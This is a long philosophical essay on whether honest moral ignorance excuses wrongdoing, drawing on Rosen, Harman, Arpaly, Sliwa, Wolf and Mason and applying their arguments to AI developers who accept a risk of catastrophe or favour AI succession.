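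Suppose the successionist did none of this, though the objections were easy to find online. In his 1999 notes, Rosen suggests that negligently failing to face a well-known objection would be enough for blame, but the 2004 argument requires more than negligence. Imagine that a colleague sends the successionist an essay by a critic, and the successionist never opens it. If they thought they ought to read it but put it off because it might be upsetting, they acted akratically and are to blame. If they thought it would be sentimental nonsense, they did not believe they were neglecting anything. Whether they are to blame then depends on how they came to think so, and they might have picked up that opinion from people they respected, without ever ignoring a doubt.

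The argument applies to the doubter in the same way. A doubter who never looked into the risk of catastrophe is to blame only if they at some point believed they should look into it and did not. Treating moral and factual ignorance alike therefore makes it harder to blame anyone for either.

### Mr Potter and the duty to listen

FitzPatrick thinks this excuses too many people. He turns Rosen's capitalist into Mr Potter, the banker in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who exploits the poor families of his town. Potter has a good general education and has lived for years alongside people who disagree with him, but he dismisses their views as naive. He never thinks he ought to listen to them, so he is not akratic.

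FitzPatrick argues that Potter's culpability depends on whether we could reasonably have expected him to take steps that would have corrected his ignorance. We could, because he had the ability and the opportunity, but was stopped by arrogance, laziness and other vices that he freely indulged. On this view, ignorance is culpable if it results from such vices, whether or not the person recognised them.

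Potter also knows how to test a belief. In business he would never rely on a single group of analysts with an interest in the answer, but he relies on such a group for his moral views. AI developers often know this too. A developer who would not trust a safety test run only by the team whose bonus depends on the result already understands why it is risky to discuss the ethics of a launch only with colleagues who want to launch.

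Levy replies that we can reasonably expect people to do only what they could do rationally, given the reasons they take themselves to have. Potter thinks his critics have nothing to teach him, so he would see listening to them as a waste of time. In *Culpable ignorance*, Levy says that people are to blame for their ignorance only if they judged that they ought to take an opportunity to learn and failed to take it through weakness of will. Harman expects Rosen to answer FitzPatrick similarly, by pointing out that nobody has time to consider every objection and that Potter's arrogance involves a false belief about which objections deserve his time.

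Philip Robichaud argues, against Levy, that a person can rationally do something if they think there is enough reason to do it, even if they don't think they must. A developer with a free evening may see enough reason to read a critic and enough reason to fix some code. Reading the critic would then be rational, so we can expect it of them. *On Culpable Ignorance and Akrasia* likewise argues that people can have the rational capacity to do better without being akratic. But fixing the code was also rational given how the developer saw the reasons, so we still need to explain why we may demand that they read the critic instead.

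FitzPatrick's point about Potter's business habits is a better answer to Levy. Potter has a reason of his own to listen, because he already accepts that interested parties need outside checks and has failed to apply this to his moral views. Levy's objection has more force for someone who has never learned to question any of their beliefs, and FitzPatrick accepts that we might have to look further into such a person's past.

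Even if FitzPatrick is right, his objection applies only to people who have handled their beliefs badly. He assumes that Potter handled his badly because he thinks the ethics of business is not especially hard. Harman calls this picture of moral learning "wholly implausible". She thinks people can hear good arguments on every side of most moral questions, reflect seriously and still get them wrong.

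### Ignorance that benefits the person who has it

Michele Moody-Adams points out that false moral beliefs are often useful to the people who hold them. Slaveholders profited from slavery, so they may have failed to see that it was wrong because they did not want to. A whole privileged class can avoid uncomfortable information in this way without its members realising it. Harman draws two objections to Rosen from this. People can be to blame for avoiding the truth even if they were never akratic about it, and they may be to blame for a belief that comes from not wanting to know, even if they broke no procedural obligation. She attributes only the first objection to Moody-Adams and admits that Rosen would deny the second, because he thinks beliefs are not things a person does.

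FitzPatrick thinks Moody-Adams too quickly treats ignorance as deliberate. FitzPatrick borrows a distinction from the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas between people who choose not to know so that they will have an excuse, and people who never chose ignorance as such but were kept from thinking by pride or comfort. Rosen can agree that the first group is to blame, because they usually realise they are neglecting a duty. Only the second group is a problem for Rosen's argument.

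Some people may also half know the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Susan, whose libertarian friends keep telling her that she has no duty to pay tax. She finds their arguments weak, but she wants to fit in, and eventually she tells herself that they are right. At some level, she still believes that not paying is wrong. Some philosophers who otherwise accept much of Rosen's argument think this belief is enough to make her blameworthy. A risk-accepter who privately finds Bostrom's argument weak, but repeats it because everyone at the company does, would be in Susan's position. But this developer would not be sincere in our sense, since they don't quite hold the belief they act on.

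Moody-Adams's observation also weakens Rosen's favourite example, because the Sumerian lord profited from slavery as much as Jefferson did. The lord may still have a better excuse. FitzPatrick cites Paul Benson's suggestion that slavery itself kept aristocrats such as Aristotle from seeing what the people they enslaved were capable of. Developers can't claim a similar excuse, because their work doesn't keep them from seeing that the people at risk want to live, and they can easily find critics of their views.

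### Forgetting is not the same as believing falsely

Harman next objects to the early steps of the argument, where Rosen treats forgetting as a kind of ignorance. Suppose a doctor forgets to check a patient's chart and prescribes a common antibiotic, and the patient, who is allergic to it, dies. On Rosen's view, the doctor is blameless unless there was some earlier akrasia, because she did not realise she should be checking the chart.

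Anne, who mistook cyanide for sugar, has an excuse because she had a false belief that, if true, would have made her act permissible, whereas Alice, who was merely unsure, has none. The doctor has no such false belief. She believes that doctors should check the chart in cases like this, but she didn't think to do it. Someone could object that she must at least have assumed she was doing nothing wrong, but Harman replies that we have to consider everything she believed, including her belief about checking charts. Harman concludes only that cases like Anne's give us no reason to excuse the doctor, not that she is to blame.

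If this is right, the search through a person's past can sometimes stop without reaching akrasia. Suppose the risk-accepter had always thought a developer should consult outside critics before a launch, but forgot in the rush of the last few weeks. They never believed it was fine not to ask, so they could be directly to blame for the omission. The successionist who dismissed an essay as sentimental nonsense is different, because they falsely believed it wasn't worth reading.

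### Does blame for the act require blame for the ignorance?

Alvarez and Littlejohn attack the premise that Rosen and Zimmerman both rely on, that Agnes is to blame for an act done in ignorance only if she is to blame for the ignorance. People can be to blame for what they do in a state even if they are not to blame for being in it. For example, Agnes is not to blame for being on Earth, but she can be to blame for what she does here. Zimmerman needs to say why ignorance of wrongdoing is special. He could say that believing an act to be wrong is a basic requirement of being responsible for it, but his opponents deny this.

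They also offer a counterexample. You write a list of ten things you think you ought to do today. Your guardian angel tells you truthfully that nine of them are obligatory and one is forbidden. You don't know which is which, so you no longer believe of any one item that you ought to do it. The angel offers to tell you which one is forbidden, but you decline and do all ten. You never did anything you believed at the time to be wrong, yet you seem blameworthy.

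Zimmerman might reply that you knew one of the ten was wrong, so by doing them all you knowingly did something wrong. This seems a reasonable answer to the example, but it leaves the premise undefended.

Rosen argues that it would be unfair to blame people for an act if they blamelessly believed there was no compelling moral reason against it. Alvarez and Littlejohn answer that careful reasoning from bad starting values may make a belief blameless as a piece of reasoning without making it blameless to act on. They also think Rosen's standard would excuse too much bad reasoning. Someone taken in by the gambler's fallacy does not see the mistake and has probably never reasoned badly on purpose, so Rosen would have to say they are not at fault even for the belief.

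Rosen infers that Bill isn't to blame for the lie because he isn't to blame for the belief behind it. But if blame for a belief and blame for acting on it go together, as Rosen thinks, we could also reason in the opposite direction. Alvarez and Littlejohn suggest starting from the thought that Bill is to blame for the lie and concluding that something was wrong with the belief as well. Rosen's argument gives us no reason to prefer one direction over the other.

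### The part of the argument that survives

Harman reports that Rosen suggested a narrower principle to her in conversation, to allow for cases like Alice's. Under this principle, ignorance can excuse people only if they don't know that their act is wrong in any sense, including that it takes an unreasonable risk. Alice knows that an even chance of poisoning someone is too high, so her ignorance doesn't excuse her. The successionist and the risk-accepter both think a 20% chance of catastrophe is acceptable, so their ignorance can still excuse them.

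Harman sets out what remains of the argument if we accept the objections about uncertainty, bad thinking and convenient ignorance. The remaining conclusion is that people who act wrongly are blameless if they have a false belief that would make the act permissible if it were true, they did not mismanage their beliefs, and their ignorance did not come from wanting to be ignorant. Both developers meet the first condition, because the developers' rule would permit going ahead if they were right about how bad a catastrophe would be. So if they also did the reading, asking and answering that their decision called for, and were not just protecting their careers, this conclusion excuses them completely.

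FitzPatrick could accept much of this, because he accepts the parity thesis and thinks only that less moral ignorance is blameless than Rosen supposes. A philosopher who judges acts only by their consequences and one who thinks some acts are forbidden whatever their consequences may each think the other badly wrong. FitzPatrick doubts that either should blame the other, as long as both have thought about the question honestly.

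Harman rejects even the narrower conclusion. She lists people who would be blameless under it, including a gangster who sincerely believes that he owes nothing to anyone outside his Mafia family and kills a shopkeeper for refusing to pay protection money. He knows that other people disagree but believes they have been fooled, and he has thought about morality as much as most of us have. Harman thinks he is plainly to blame for the murder. If she is right, he must be to blame for something other than the way he formed his beliefs.

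## The argument that moral ignorance does not excuse

Harman's gangster knows that he is killing an innocent shopkeeper for money. Philosophers who blame him often hold a quality-of-will theory, on which blame depends on the good will, ill will or indifference that an act expresses towards other people. The gangster doesn't care enough about the shopkeeper's life, however carefully he has thought about the ethics of loyalty.

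Without any special rule, the theory excuses Anne, who put cyanide in Bill's coffee believing it was sugar. She may have cared about Bill as much as anyone could, but her concern didn't stop her because she didn't know she was poisoning him. The gangster, by contrast, already knows the facts that should have stopped him.

### Caring about people and caring about morality

A person can care about morality de dicto, by wanting to do the right thing as such, or de re, by caring about the things that in fact matter morally, such as whether someone gets hurt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a matching distinction about awareness, using the example of John, who has a button that starts the treadmill Mary is standing on. He has de dicto awareness of the act's moral significance if he thinks that pressing the button is wrong, and de re awareness if he thinks only that it will harm Mary.

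A person can have either kind of concern without the other. Suppose two developers each cancel a launch. One has concluded that launching would be wrong but is unmoved by the thought of people dying. The other can't bear the thought of people dying and never asks whether launching would be wrong. The gangster has plenty of de dicto concern, because he wants to live morally and believes he does.

Harman adopts Arpaly's account, on which an act is blameworthy if it results from caring too little, de re, about what is morally significant. Applying this account requires a view about what is morally significant. Harman points out that if utilitarianism is true, breaking a promise is not significant in itself, so a desire to keep promises would not count as the right sort of concern. Our comparison avoids this difficulty only because we stipulated that a catastrophe would be terrible.

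Alvarez and Littlejohn ask why de dicto concern should decide who deserves blame. Suppose a man extorts money from vulnerable people. They find it neither fair nor plausible to blame him if he regards extortion as immoral but excuse him if he doesn't. That would treat respect for the label "immoral" as more important than respect for the people whose suffering makes extortion immoral. They leave open whether acting against one's conscience is also blameworthy.

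Weatherson (2014) is harsher about de dicto concern in an earlier paper, *Running Risks Morally*. He borrows Michael Smith's term "moral fetishism" for being motivated by rightness as such. Someone who saved a drowning child only because it was right, and felt nothing for the child, would seem to lack something that good people have. Sepielli (2016) replies that there is nothing bad about this motive. It can also be useful, since a successionist who wants to get morality right has a reason to reread the critics, whereas one who cares only about filling the universe with happy minds may see no point in doing so.

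### Two explanations of Anne's innocence

The argument for the parity thesis starts from the case of Anne. Harman (2019), in *Ethics is Hard! What Follows?*, considers two explanations of why someone like her is blameless: she didn't know she was poisoning anyone, or she didn't know she was doing anything wrong. Both are true of Anne, but only the second is true of the gangster, who knows that he is killing.

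Harman argues that the first explanation is enough. Once we learn that Anne thought she was adding sugar, we don't need to ask about her moral beliefs. Her innocence therefore gives us no reason to think that moral ignorance excuses. On Harman's view, blame depends on whether anything in a person's whole state of mind could be grounds for it. A slaveholder knows that he is enslaving someone, and Harman thinks that knowledge is grounds enough.

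This is a good reply to the argument from analogy, but it doesn't establish the asymmetry thesis, because Anne's case fits either explanation. To choose between them, we have to look at people who know the facts but get the morality wrong. Harman thinks the gangster is obviously to blame. Rosen could grant that the gangster seems to be to blame and still think we should give up that judgement.

### False moral beliefs that deserve blame

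Harman agrees with Rosen that if the gangster's belief that he may kill the shopkeeper were blameless, he would be blameless for acting on it. But she thinks he is blameworthy for acting on it, so she concludes that the belief is blameworthy too. On her view, people have a moral obligation to believe the moral truths relevant to what they do, and they can violate this obligation even if they have met every procedural epistemic obligation.

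Rosen thinks any blame for the killing must derive from blame for the ignorance behind it. Harman thinks the belief and the killing are blameworthy for similar reasons, and that neither derives its blame from the other. Believing that an act is wrong because it would end someone's life is a way of caring about that life. In holding his belief, the gangster places too little value on the shopkeeper's life, which is already an objectionable attitude towards the shopkeeper.

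Harman makes an exception for false moral beliefs that come from blameless factual mistakes. Suppose reputable neuroscientists had convinced a developer that everyone's mind would survive in digital form, and the developer concluded that AI succession was harmless. This conclusion would not show too little concern for anyone.

Harman has given two answers to the objection that it seems odd to blame people for beliefs that their evidence supports. In 2011 she doubted that the gangster's evidence does support his belief, but said that he would be blameworthy even if it did. He would then be unlucky, because his circumstances had made him a morally bad person in some respects. In *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far* (2019), however, she grants that people are not to blame for acting on justified beliefs if they formed them responsibly. She proposes that false beliefs are never justified if they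 are purely moral, because ordinary life gives everyone too much evidence against them. The gangster's own pain is evidence that pain is bad, and his plans for the future are evidence that other people's survival matters too. His Mafia family's teaching can't outweigh this evidence.

She doesn't claim that the truth is easy to see. Seeing it may require only a new way of looking at something familiar, but nobody can guarantee that they will have that insight.

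Harman calls the proposal speculative, and it is more convincing for some moral beliefs than for others. A developer who wants to see their children grow up has strong evidence that eight billion deaths would matter. But wanting to live gives them much less evidence about whether happy future lives could make up for lives lost now. Philosophers with the same ordinary experience have argued about that for decades, and it is hard to believe that all those who got it wrong had sufficient evidence for the right answer.

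Harman also denies that a sincere wrongdoer is always less blameworthy than one who knows better. She imagines two men who work to keep same-sex marriage illegal. Kurt believes such marriages are wrong, while Louis thinks they are fine but does the work for money. A gay man named Mark can resent both of them for working against his rights. He can also resent Kurt, but not Louis, for believing that his relationship is worth less than a heterosexual one. Harman concludes that Kurt is more blameworthy.

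The same reasoning implies that a sincere successionist is worse than a developer who thinks the launch is a terrible wrong but goes ahead for the stock options, which seems doubtful. We could resent the successionist for thinking that our deaths wouldn't matter, but we could also resent the other developer for knowing that our lives matter and sacrificing them for money. Mark likewise has a complaint against Louis that he doesn't have against Kurt. Harman's example does show that a wrongdoer's sincerity can insult the victim in addition to the injury, but it doesn't show that this insult is worse than being betrayed by someone who knows the act is wrong.

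### Can it be reasonable to do something terrible?

If a person reasonably judges that they should do something, it seems reasonable for them to do it. Philosophers call this the Enkratic Principle. It creates a problem for Alvarez and Littlejohn, who would blame Bill, in Rosen's example, for lying to his wife. If Bill's careful thinking made it reasonable for him to conclude that he should lie, they are blaming him for acting reasonably.

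Alvarez and Littlejohn answer that the principle only ties the two verdicts together, so the judgement and the lie could both have been unreasonable. Their example is a sexist father from the 1950s who thinks his daughters should not get an education and is upset when they leave for university. His anger fits his moral beliefs perfectly, but he is angry that his daughters' lives are going well. Alvarez and Littlejohn see no need to call the anger reasonable, and the beliefs that produce it may be unreasonable too.

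Alvarez and Littlejohn also distinguish procedural from substantive rationality. A person is procedurally rational if their judgements and actions follow properly from the beliefs and values they started with. Substantive rationality also requires seeing what matters and how much. Bill was rational only in the procedural sense. They quote the philosopher Philippa Foot, who asked what would be so important about practical rationality "if it would license or even mandate disgraceful actions".

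The successionist also reasons faultlessly from L = 0, so checking the arithmetic can't reveal what is wrong. Rosen could accept this and say that blame should depend on procedural rationality because nobody chooses their starting values. Alvarez and Littlejohn reply that most adults have the capacity and the opportunity to reflect on those values and correct them. Their reply is more plausible for Bill, who only has to see that his own interests don't automatically come first, than for someone who has followed a long philosophical argument to a false conclusion.

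### Robespierre's principles

Weatherson (2019) argues in *Normative Externalism* that people should live up to the correct principles, and that it is not important for them to live up to their own. According to Russell's (2020) review, the book's central example is Maximilien Robespierre, the architect of the Terror during the French Revolution, who lived by his principles and had people executed for them. Weatherson thinks we should wish that such people had been more hypocritical, so he denies that hypocrisy is a vice.

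Weatherson's opponents could say that people should follow the principles it is *rational* for them to accept. He thinks this leads to a dilemma. If a principle is rational whenever it fits a person's other beliefs and intuitions, then a consistent fanatic's principles are rational. Weatherson gives the example of Antoine, whose coherent beliefs imply that certain pranksters deserve to die. If a principle is rational only when the evidence supports it, whatever the person thinks, then Antoine's principles are not rational. But then we are judging Antoine by a standard outside his own outlook, which is what Weatherson recommends.

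Russell suggests a third option: people have a legitimate excuse if they did the best they could with the evidence they had and the evidence they should have had. This wouldn't excuse Robespierre, who ignored the cruelty in front of him, or a successionist who never listened to the people at risk. But it would excuse a successionist who did everything a decision of this size calls for and still got the answer wrong, so anyone who accepts Russell's suggestion is close to the parity thesis again.

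Russell also discusses Rosen's example of Bonnie, who takes a cab from a family who have been waiting in the rain. A virus has left her unable to see that other people's interests give her reasons to act. Weatherson apparently doesn't think she is blameless, but Russell objects that she is if the family's interests now seem as trivial to her as the rule against eating peas with a spoon.

Critics of moral ignorance as an excuse disagree about people like Bonnie, who cannot grasp the relevant moral facts. Alvarez and Littlejohn say that such people have no obligation to act on those facts, and so have nothing to excuse. Harman is inclined to blame even a psychopath who knows that his victims suffer and doesn't care, because the victims' families would be right to resent him. A developer would find it hard to claim Bonnie's inability, since someone who apologises for being late and worries about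 a sick colleague can see that other people's interests matter.

### Huckleberry Finn and Ted

Arpaly gives a different argument against the excuse, using people who do the right thing while believing it is wrong. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck comes to believe that this is stealing from Jim's owner and resolves to turn him in, but when the chance comes, he can't do it. Arpaly supposes this is partly because Huck has begun to notice, during their time on the raft, that Jim is a person like himself and his friends. Huck never concludes that helping Jim is right, and he thinks he is being bad.

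In her other, less dramatic example, Ted was brought up to believe that drinking, gambling and sex outside marriage are wrong. He does all three and decides that he is "not a moral kinda guy", though he keeps his promises and doesn't want people to be miserable. When his friend Clarissa is in a serious emotional crisis, Ted buys her a drink to cheer her up and get her to talk, and feels guilty because he thinks buying alcohol is immoral. Arpaly thinks that both Ted and Huck deserve esteem because they acted for the reasons that made their acts right.

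Her argument then runs as follows:

1. If honest moral ignorance excuses, it works in the same way as honest factual ignorance.
2. Honest factual ignorance cancels credit as well as blame.
3. So if honest moral ignorance excuses, people who do right while honestly believing it is wrong deserve no credit.
4. But Huck and Ted do deserve credit.
5. So honest moral ignorance does not excuse.

She supports the second step with the example of someone who buys a trinket. If the seller secretly passes the money to terrorists, the buyer is not to blame for the suffering it causes. If the seller secretly gives it to a good charity, the buyer gets no credit for the suffering it relieves.

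Arpaly thinks some false moral beliefs are not signs of bad character. For a long time, almost everyone in many places thought masturbation was wrong, and Immanuel Kant thought it was even worse than suicide. Most people had no motive for believing this. They had learned it from others and never heard anyone question it. Arpaly regards this as an honest mistake, but she does not excuse the people who were cruel to children because of it.

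We can test her argument on a developer. Suppose a utilitarian developer is convinced that they ought to launch a system that may kill everyone, because the machines that replace us would be happier. On launch day they think of the people who would die, cannot go through with it, and go home ashamed of their weakness. If they deserve credit for stopping despite their false moral belief, it is harder to see why the same belief should excuse a colleague who does launch.

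### Does Huck deserve credit?

Zimmerman rejects the fourth step. Arpaly reports that he even calls Huck blameworthy, since Huck does something he believes is wrong. Most philosophers would find this hard to accept, because they think a person can be blameworthy only for doing wrong, and helping Jim was right. Zimmerman's verdict would be easier to defend if Huck were trying to hurt people, like someone who hands out vitamins believing they are poison, but Huck is trying to keep Jim from harm.

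A milder response is that Huck deserves neither blame nor credit. Zoë Johnson King, who defends de dicto concern, argues that people earn credit by doing the right thing deliberately, whereas someone moved only by the features that make it right does the right thing by accident. Sympathy for a friend, for example, could lead a person to hide a friend who had committed a murder. On Arpaly's description, though, Huck responds to Jim's humanity, which is what makes it right to help him, so he hardly does the right thing by accident. And if Huck had acted on a concern to do the right thing, he would have sent Jim back to slavery.

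Paulina Sliwa holds that people deserve praise only if they know they are doing right. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists her among those who think moral responsibility depends on de dicto awareness, but Harman doubts that Sliwa would also require moral knowledge for blame.

Defenders of moral ignorance as an excuse could separate praise and blame the other way round, requiring moral knowledge only for blame. Rosen's argument is about fairness, and too much praise isn't usually unfair to anyone. Huck could then get credit, and the successionist could be excused. But moral ignorance would no longer work like factual ignorance, which rules out both praise and blame. Defenders would have to give up the comparison with Anne and rely on fairness alone.

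Harman praises Huck for protecting Jim but blames him for believing that he ought to turn Jim in. On her view, either Huck cares about Jim's humanity but not fully, or he has two conflicting attitudes to it, much as someone can believe they will be away on Tuesday while also planning to have lunch in the cafeteria that day. This lets her avoid calling Huck's belief innocent, but it seems harsh to blame a boy for a belief that his whole society taught him. Arpaly, by contrast, can call the belief an honest mistake.

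### The doubter and the successionist

Quality-of-will theories treat the doubter much like Anne. If the low estimate is honest, going ahead doesn't express indifference to anyone.

The successionist in the table sets L at zero, which directly reflects how little concern they have for the people who would die. Harman would blame the developer for this belief as well as for the launch, no matter how many critics they had read.

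Suppose that another successionist cares deeply about minds and wellbeing. This developer gives to charity, would grieve for the people who died, and accepts that their deaths would be terrible. The developer agrees with our earlier figure of 100 for the badness of the deaths alone, but thinks that the machines' happy lives would make up for 98 of it and for the whole of the lost human future, which leaves an L of 2. The expected loss is 0.4 and the expected benefit is 0.8, so the developer goes ahead. Assume that the predictions about the machines are correct, so that the only mistake is thinking that benefits to the machines can compensate for killing people.

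Two of Harman's examples resemble this. In one, Dawn believes that she must always answer direct questions honestly. When a violent man asks whether her friend Ethan is hiding in her house, she says yes, and the man beats Ethan up. In the other, a father is so devoted to fairness that he flips a coin to decide which of his children gets a pack of Pokémon cards, even though his son has been longing for them and his daughter claims to want them only out of spite. Honesty and fairness do matter, but Harman thinks both people are to blame, because Dawn didn't care enough about protecting Ethan and the father didn't care enough about making his children happy.

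By the same reasoning, the caring successionist doesn't care enough about the people who would die. The successionist feels the loss of each life, but treats people as replaceable and ignores their refusal to be replaced. If a friend loved us but would still trade our life for two happier strangers, it would be natural to say that something was missing from that love.

The theory would be trivial if caring enough about people just meant giving their interests the correct moral weight. Anyone who got the weight wrong would then care too little by definition, and lack of concern would be another name for moral mistakes rather than an explanation of why they are blameworthy. Harman can avoid this to some extent, because she thinks caring is a real psychological state that can diverge from moral belief, as it does in Huck. But she also counts moral belief as one form of caring, so on her view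 a purely moral mistake about killing always involves some failure to care.

Arpaly's version allows more leniency toward the caring successionist. She ties blame to a lack of good will and accepts that a false moral belief can be an honest mistake. If this developer cares about people as much as someone who would stop, and the two differ only over a difficult argument, there may be little ill will or indifference to blame. The developer's concern would then reduce their blame, but their ignorance would still not be an excuse in itself.

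We can infer how much that is from what the developer would give up to reduce the risk. Suppose a slower launch would cut the risk from 20% to 10% but reduce the benefits of success. Going ahead now has an expected net value of 0.4 on the caring successionist's figures, so they should accept the slower launch unless it reduces the benefits by more than a third. A successionist with L at zero should refuse if it reduces them by more than a ninth, and would accept a smaller reduction only because a catastrophe would prevent success. A developer who claims to grieve for the victims but won't give up a fifth of the benefits to halve the risk gives those deaths less weight than they claim.

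### Taking the same risk as everyone else

The risk-accepter might say they can't be indifferent to other people, because they and their family would die in the catastrophe too. Sharing the risk is some evidence of good faith. A developer who has built a private bunker and expects to survive in it shows a contempt for everyone else that the risk-accepter does not.

Even so, sharing a danger with others doesn't show enough concern for them. Häggström's taxi driver would have died with the passengers if the jump across the bridge had failed, but the passengers still had a right to refuse. Weatherson gives the example of someone who habitually runs red lights, knowing that the people they might hit are valuable. We don't excuse this driver just because they could also die in the crash.

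Some of Harman's wrongdoers are even-handed in the same way, claiming no privilege that they would deny to others. One gang member kills an innocent member of a rival gang in revenge. He knows that a rival might do the same to him, and he doesn't think the rival would be acting wrongly. The ancient slaveholder thinks his enemies could permissibly have enslaved him if they had won the war. Harman still blames the gang member, because his willingness to be killed under the same rule doesn't help the man he kills.

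A developer who accepts the risk has also chosen it, unlike the people who would refuse it. The developer's children can't consent on anyone else's behalf, and young children can't even consent for themselves. Including them shows that the developer would take this risk with people they love, but not that they have the right to take it. If the developer is careless about their own life, or too excited by the project to think much about dying, their willingness to risk their life is even weaker evidence that they care about others.

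Asking what the developer would do if their own family objected would be more revealing. A developer who would cancel the launch because their partner begged them to, but not because millions of strangers did, already understands why a refusal matters and ignores everyone else's. One who would override their partner too treats everyone alike, but on a quality-of-will theory they are still to blame, because they know that people have refused the risk and impose it on them anyway.

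## Partial excuses: hard questions, upbringing and professional surroundings

Rosen would fully excuse the successionist and the risk-accepter if they came by their moral views blamelessly, while Harman would blame them regardless. Other philosophers hold that a false moral belief can reduce the blame a person deserves without removing it.

### Less to blame, but still to blame

*Excuse without Exculpation* (Sliwa 2020) argues that excuses come in different strengths, though philosophers often treat them as removing blame entirely. A crippling migraine is a better excuse for missing a friend's birthday party than a slight headache. People also make excuses while asking for forgiveness, for example when they apologize for snapping at someone and explain that they were anxious. There would be nothing to forgive if the excuse removed all the blame.

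Sliwa measures blame by what a wrong changes between people, which she calls its "normative footprint". The wrongdoer may owe an explanation, an apology or compensation, and ought to feel regret or shame. The victim may have a right to be angry and to stop trusting the wrongdoer. An excuse makes these changes smaller.

Sliwa compares cases that differ only in what the wrongdoer knows about morality. Sara and Tom are planning a wedding and wonder whether it would be fair to ask his parents, who are richer, to pay more than hers. Suppose it would be unfair. In one version, a sensible friend wrongly tells them it is fine, and they ask. In the other, the friend tells them it is unfair, and they believe her but ask anyway. Tom's parents have more reason to be upset in the second version, so Sliwa concludes that moral ignorance can reduce blame.

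To show that it doesn't remove blame, she imagines a journalist who deceives her family about a dangerous trip because a friend wrongly told her this was permissible. When the journalist realises her mistake, she owes them an apology. If someone had instead slipped her a drug that made her hear voices ordering her to deceive them, the family would have no right to insist on one.

Sliwa deliberately chooses mild cases. Psychologists have found that people struggle to set aside what they know when they predict the behaviour of someone who doesn't know it, so we may blame Harman's gangster partly because we can't quite believe that he doesn't know murder is wrong. But mild cases can mislead too, because ignorance may reduce blame much less when the belief itself demeans the victim. Sara and Tom's mistake expresses no contempt for his parents, whereas Kurt's belief is itself an insult to the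 couples he harms by campaigning against same-sex marriage. Sliwa allows that ignorance sometimes doesn't reduce blame at all, and she gives no formula for how much it does.

Suppose a developer wrongly launches and everyone survives. In Sliwa's terms, the consequences might be these:

| | Developer who knew it was wrong | Successionist | Risk-accepter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer owes | A public apology, a full account and some form of amends | An apology and a full account | An apology and a full account |
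| What other people may feel | Betrayed | Insulted that their deaths counted for nothing | Angry that nobody asked them |
| Whether people should trust the developer with another launch | No | No | Only under outside control |

The risk-accepter benefits most from the excuse, since this developer did think that the deaths would matter.

Sliwa also thinks that factual ignorance reduces blame without removing it. She discusses Rosen's example of Goldberg, an investigator who weighs the evidence carefully and accuses Himmelfarb of embezzlement, not knowing that a colleague has framed Himmelfarb. In her version, Himmelfarb goes to prison. Sliwa thinks Goldberg ought to feel deep regret and help clear Himmelfarb's name, and that he has these duties because he is partly to blame. By the same reasoning, even a developer who honestly doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe would deserve some blame.

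But people can owe amends without being to blame. A guest who trips on a loose carpet and breaks a vase might feel bound to replace it. Rosen accepts that morally ignorant wrongdoers should apologise and make amends, but denies that owing these things makes them blameworthy. If he is right, the journalist's duty to apologise doesn't show that she is to blame. Sliwa's case that ignorance can reduce blame is therefore stronger than her case that some blame always remains.

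### JoJo and the ability to see what is right

A person's upbringing might explain why some moral ignorance deserves leniency. The best-known example is JoJo, from *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (Wolf 1987). JoJo is the favourite son of Jo the First, the sadistic dictator of a small country. He grows up watching his father work and comes to share his values. As an adult, he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, he answers with a resounding yes.

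On what Wolf calls the deep self view, people are responsible for what they do if their desires control their actions and their deepest values control their desires. JoJo meets both conditions. Wolf still doubts that he is responsible, because it is unclear whether anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently. The fact that he didn't choose his deepest values can't be enough to excuse him, since nobody chooses theirs. She therefore adds a third condition, that the deep self must be sane, which for her includes the ability to tell right from wrong, and JoJo's upbringing has left him without this ability. She thinks that Nazis, slaveholders and male chauvinists may also have been not fully responsible, because their societies gave them mistaken values that they couldn't help having.

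In *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, Faraci and Shoemaker (2010) found that their students needed a lot of coaching before they agreed that JoJo is not responsible, and participants in their experiment also blamed him. They object that Wolf shows only that JoJo doesn't know torture is wrong, not that he can't know it. They suggest that the harder it is for people to see the moral truth, the less they are to blame. That would allow a partial excuse for people much less isolated than JoJo.

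Mason (2015), in *Moral ignorance and blameworthiness*, distinguishes two kinds of blameworthiness. People are blameworthy in the ordinary way when they know, at some level, that they are acting wrongly, like a chief executive who wants profits and tells the staff not to say how they got them. People are what she calls objectively blameworthy when they have no idea they are acting wrongly but their callousness or cruelty is really their own. JoJo is blameworthy in this second way, but his terrible upbringing is a reason for clemency. Everyone's character has a history, so Mason limits clemency to people whose history damaged them. She offers none to what she calls moral outliers, who do dreadful things despite a normal upbringing.

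Mason (2024), in *Replies to Driver, Johnson King and Markovits*, extends ordinary blame to people who didn't know they were acting wrongly but should have known better. She means people who could have reached a better answer from moral beliefs they already held, if they had tried harder. She thinks this is true of most people who act in moral ignorance. JoJo could reach a better answer only with extensive teaching, so we can blame him only in a more detached way.

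Most developers already hold beliefs that could lead them to a better answer. The successionist would presumably object to a stranger taking a 20% chance of killing them to make room for someone happier. The risk-accepter expects a surgeon to ask before operating. If both applied these beliefs to the launch, they would see what was wrong with it, so Mason would blame them in the ordinary way.

A consistent utilitarian is a harder case. If someone's most basic belief is that only total wellbeing matters, trying harder may make them more confident in the launch. Mason treats people with very different ethical theories as members of the same moral community, so she would probably look for beliefs that conflict with the developer's utilitarianism, such as a conviction that promises matter even when breaking them would do more good. A developer with no such beliefs would be closer to JoJo, even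 with a normal childhood and a doctorate.

### How far a laboratory resembles JoJo's palace

The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed many AI researchers off the record, described their circles to the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026. One man at a workshop told Sun he was worried that the "monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge after advanced AI arrived. Another influential person said he was much more interested in what AIs would do with one another in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. Sun calls such views "successionist-lite".

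According to Sun, "doomer" has become a low-status label in Silicon Valley, which discourages young people from working on safety. She also thinks the AI community is so insular that its members don't realise how little their utopia appeals to everyone else. For example, many of them look forward to a life of leisure on a guaranteed income, while most Americans want to work.

Academic studies of developers describe related problems. *The ethical wisdom of AI developers* (Griffin 2024) lists a fixation on innovation, the narrow scope of technical work, limited opportunities for reflection, and incentives that favour profit and prestige. *Excuses, excuses* (2025) finds that developers lack a strong community to which they can bring their choices for ethical scrutiny. It also discusses the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to hold any one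 of them responsible. The evidence is limited, since *The Ethical Agency of AI Developers*, which describes itself as the first study of its kind, rests on interviews with 40 people.

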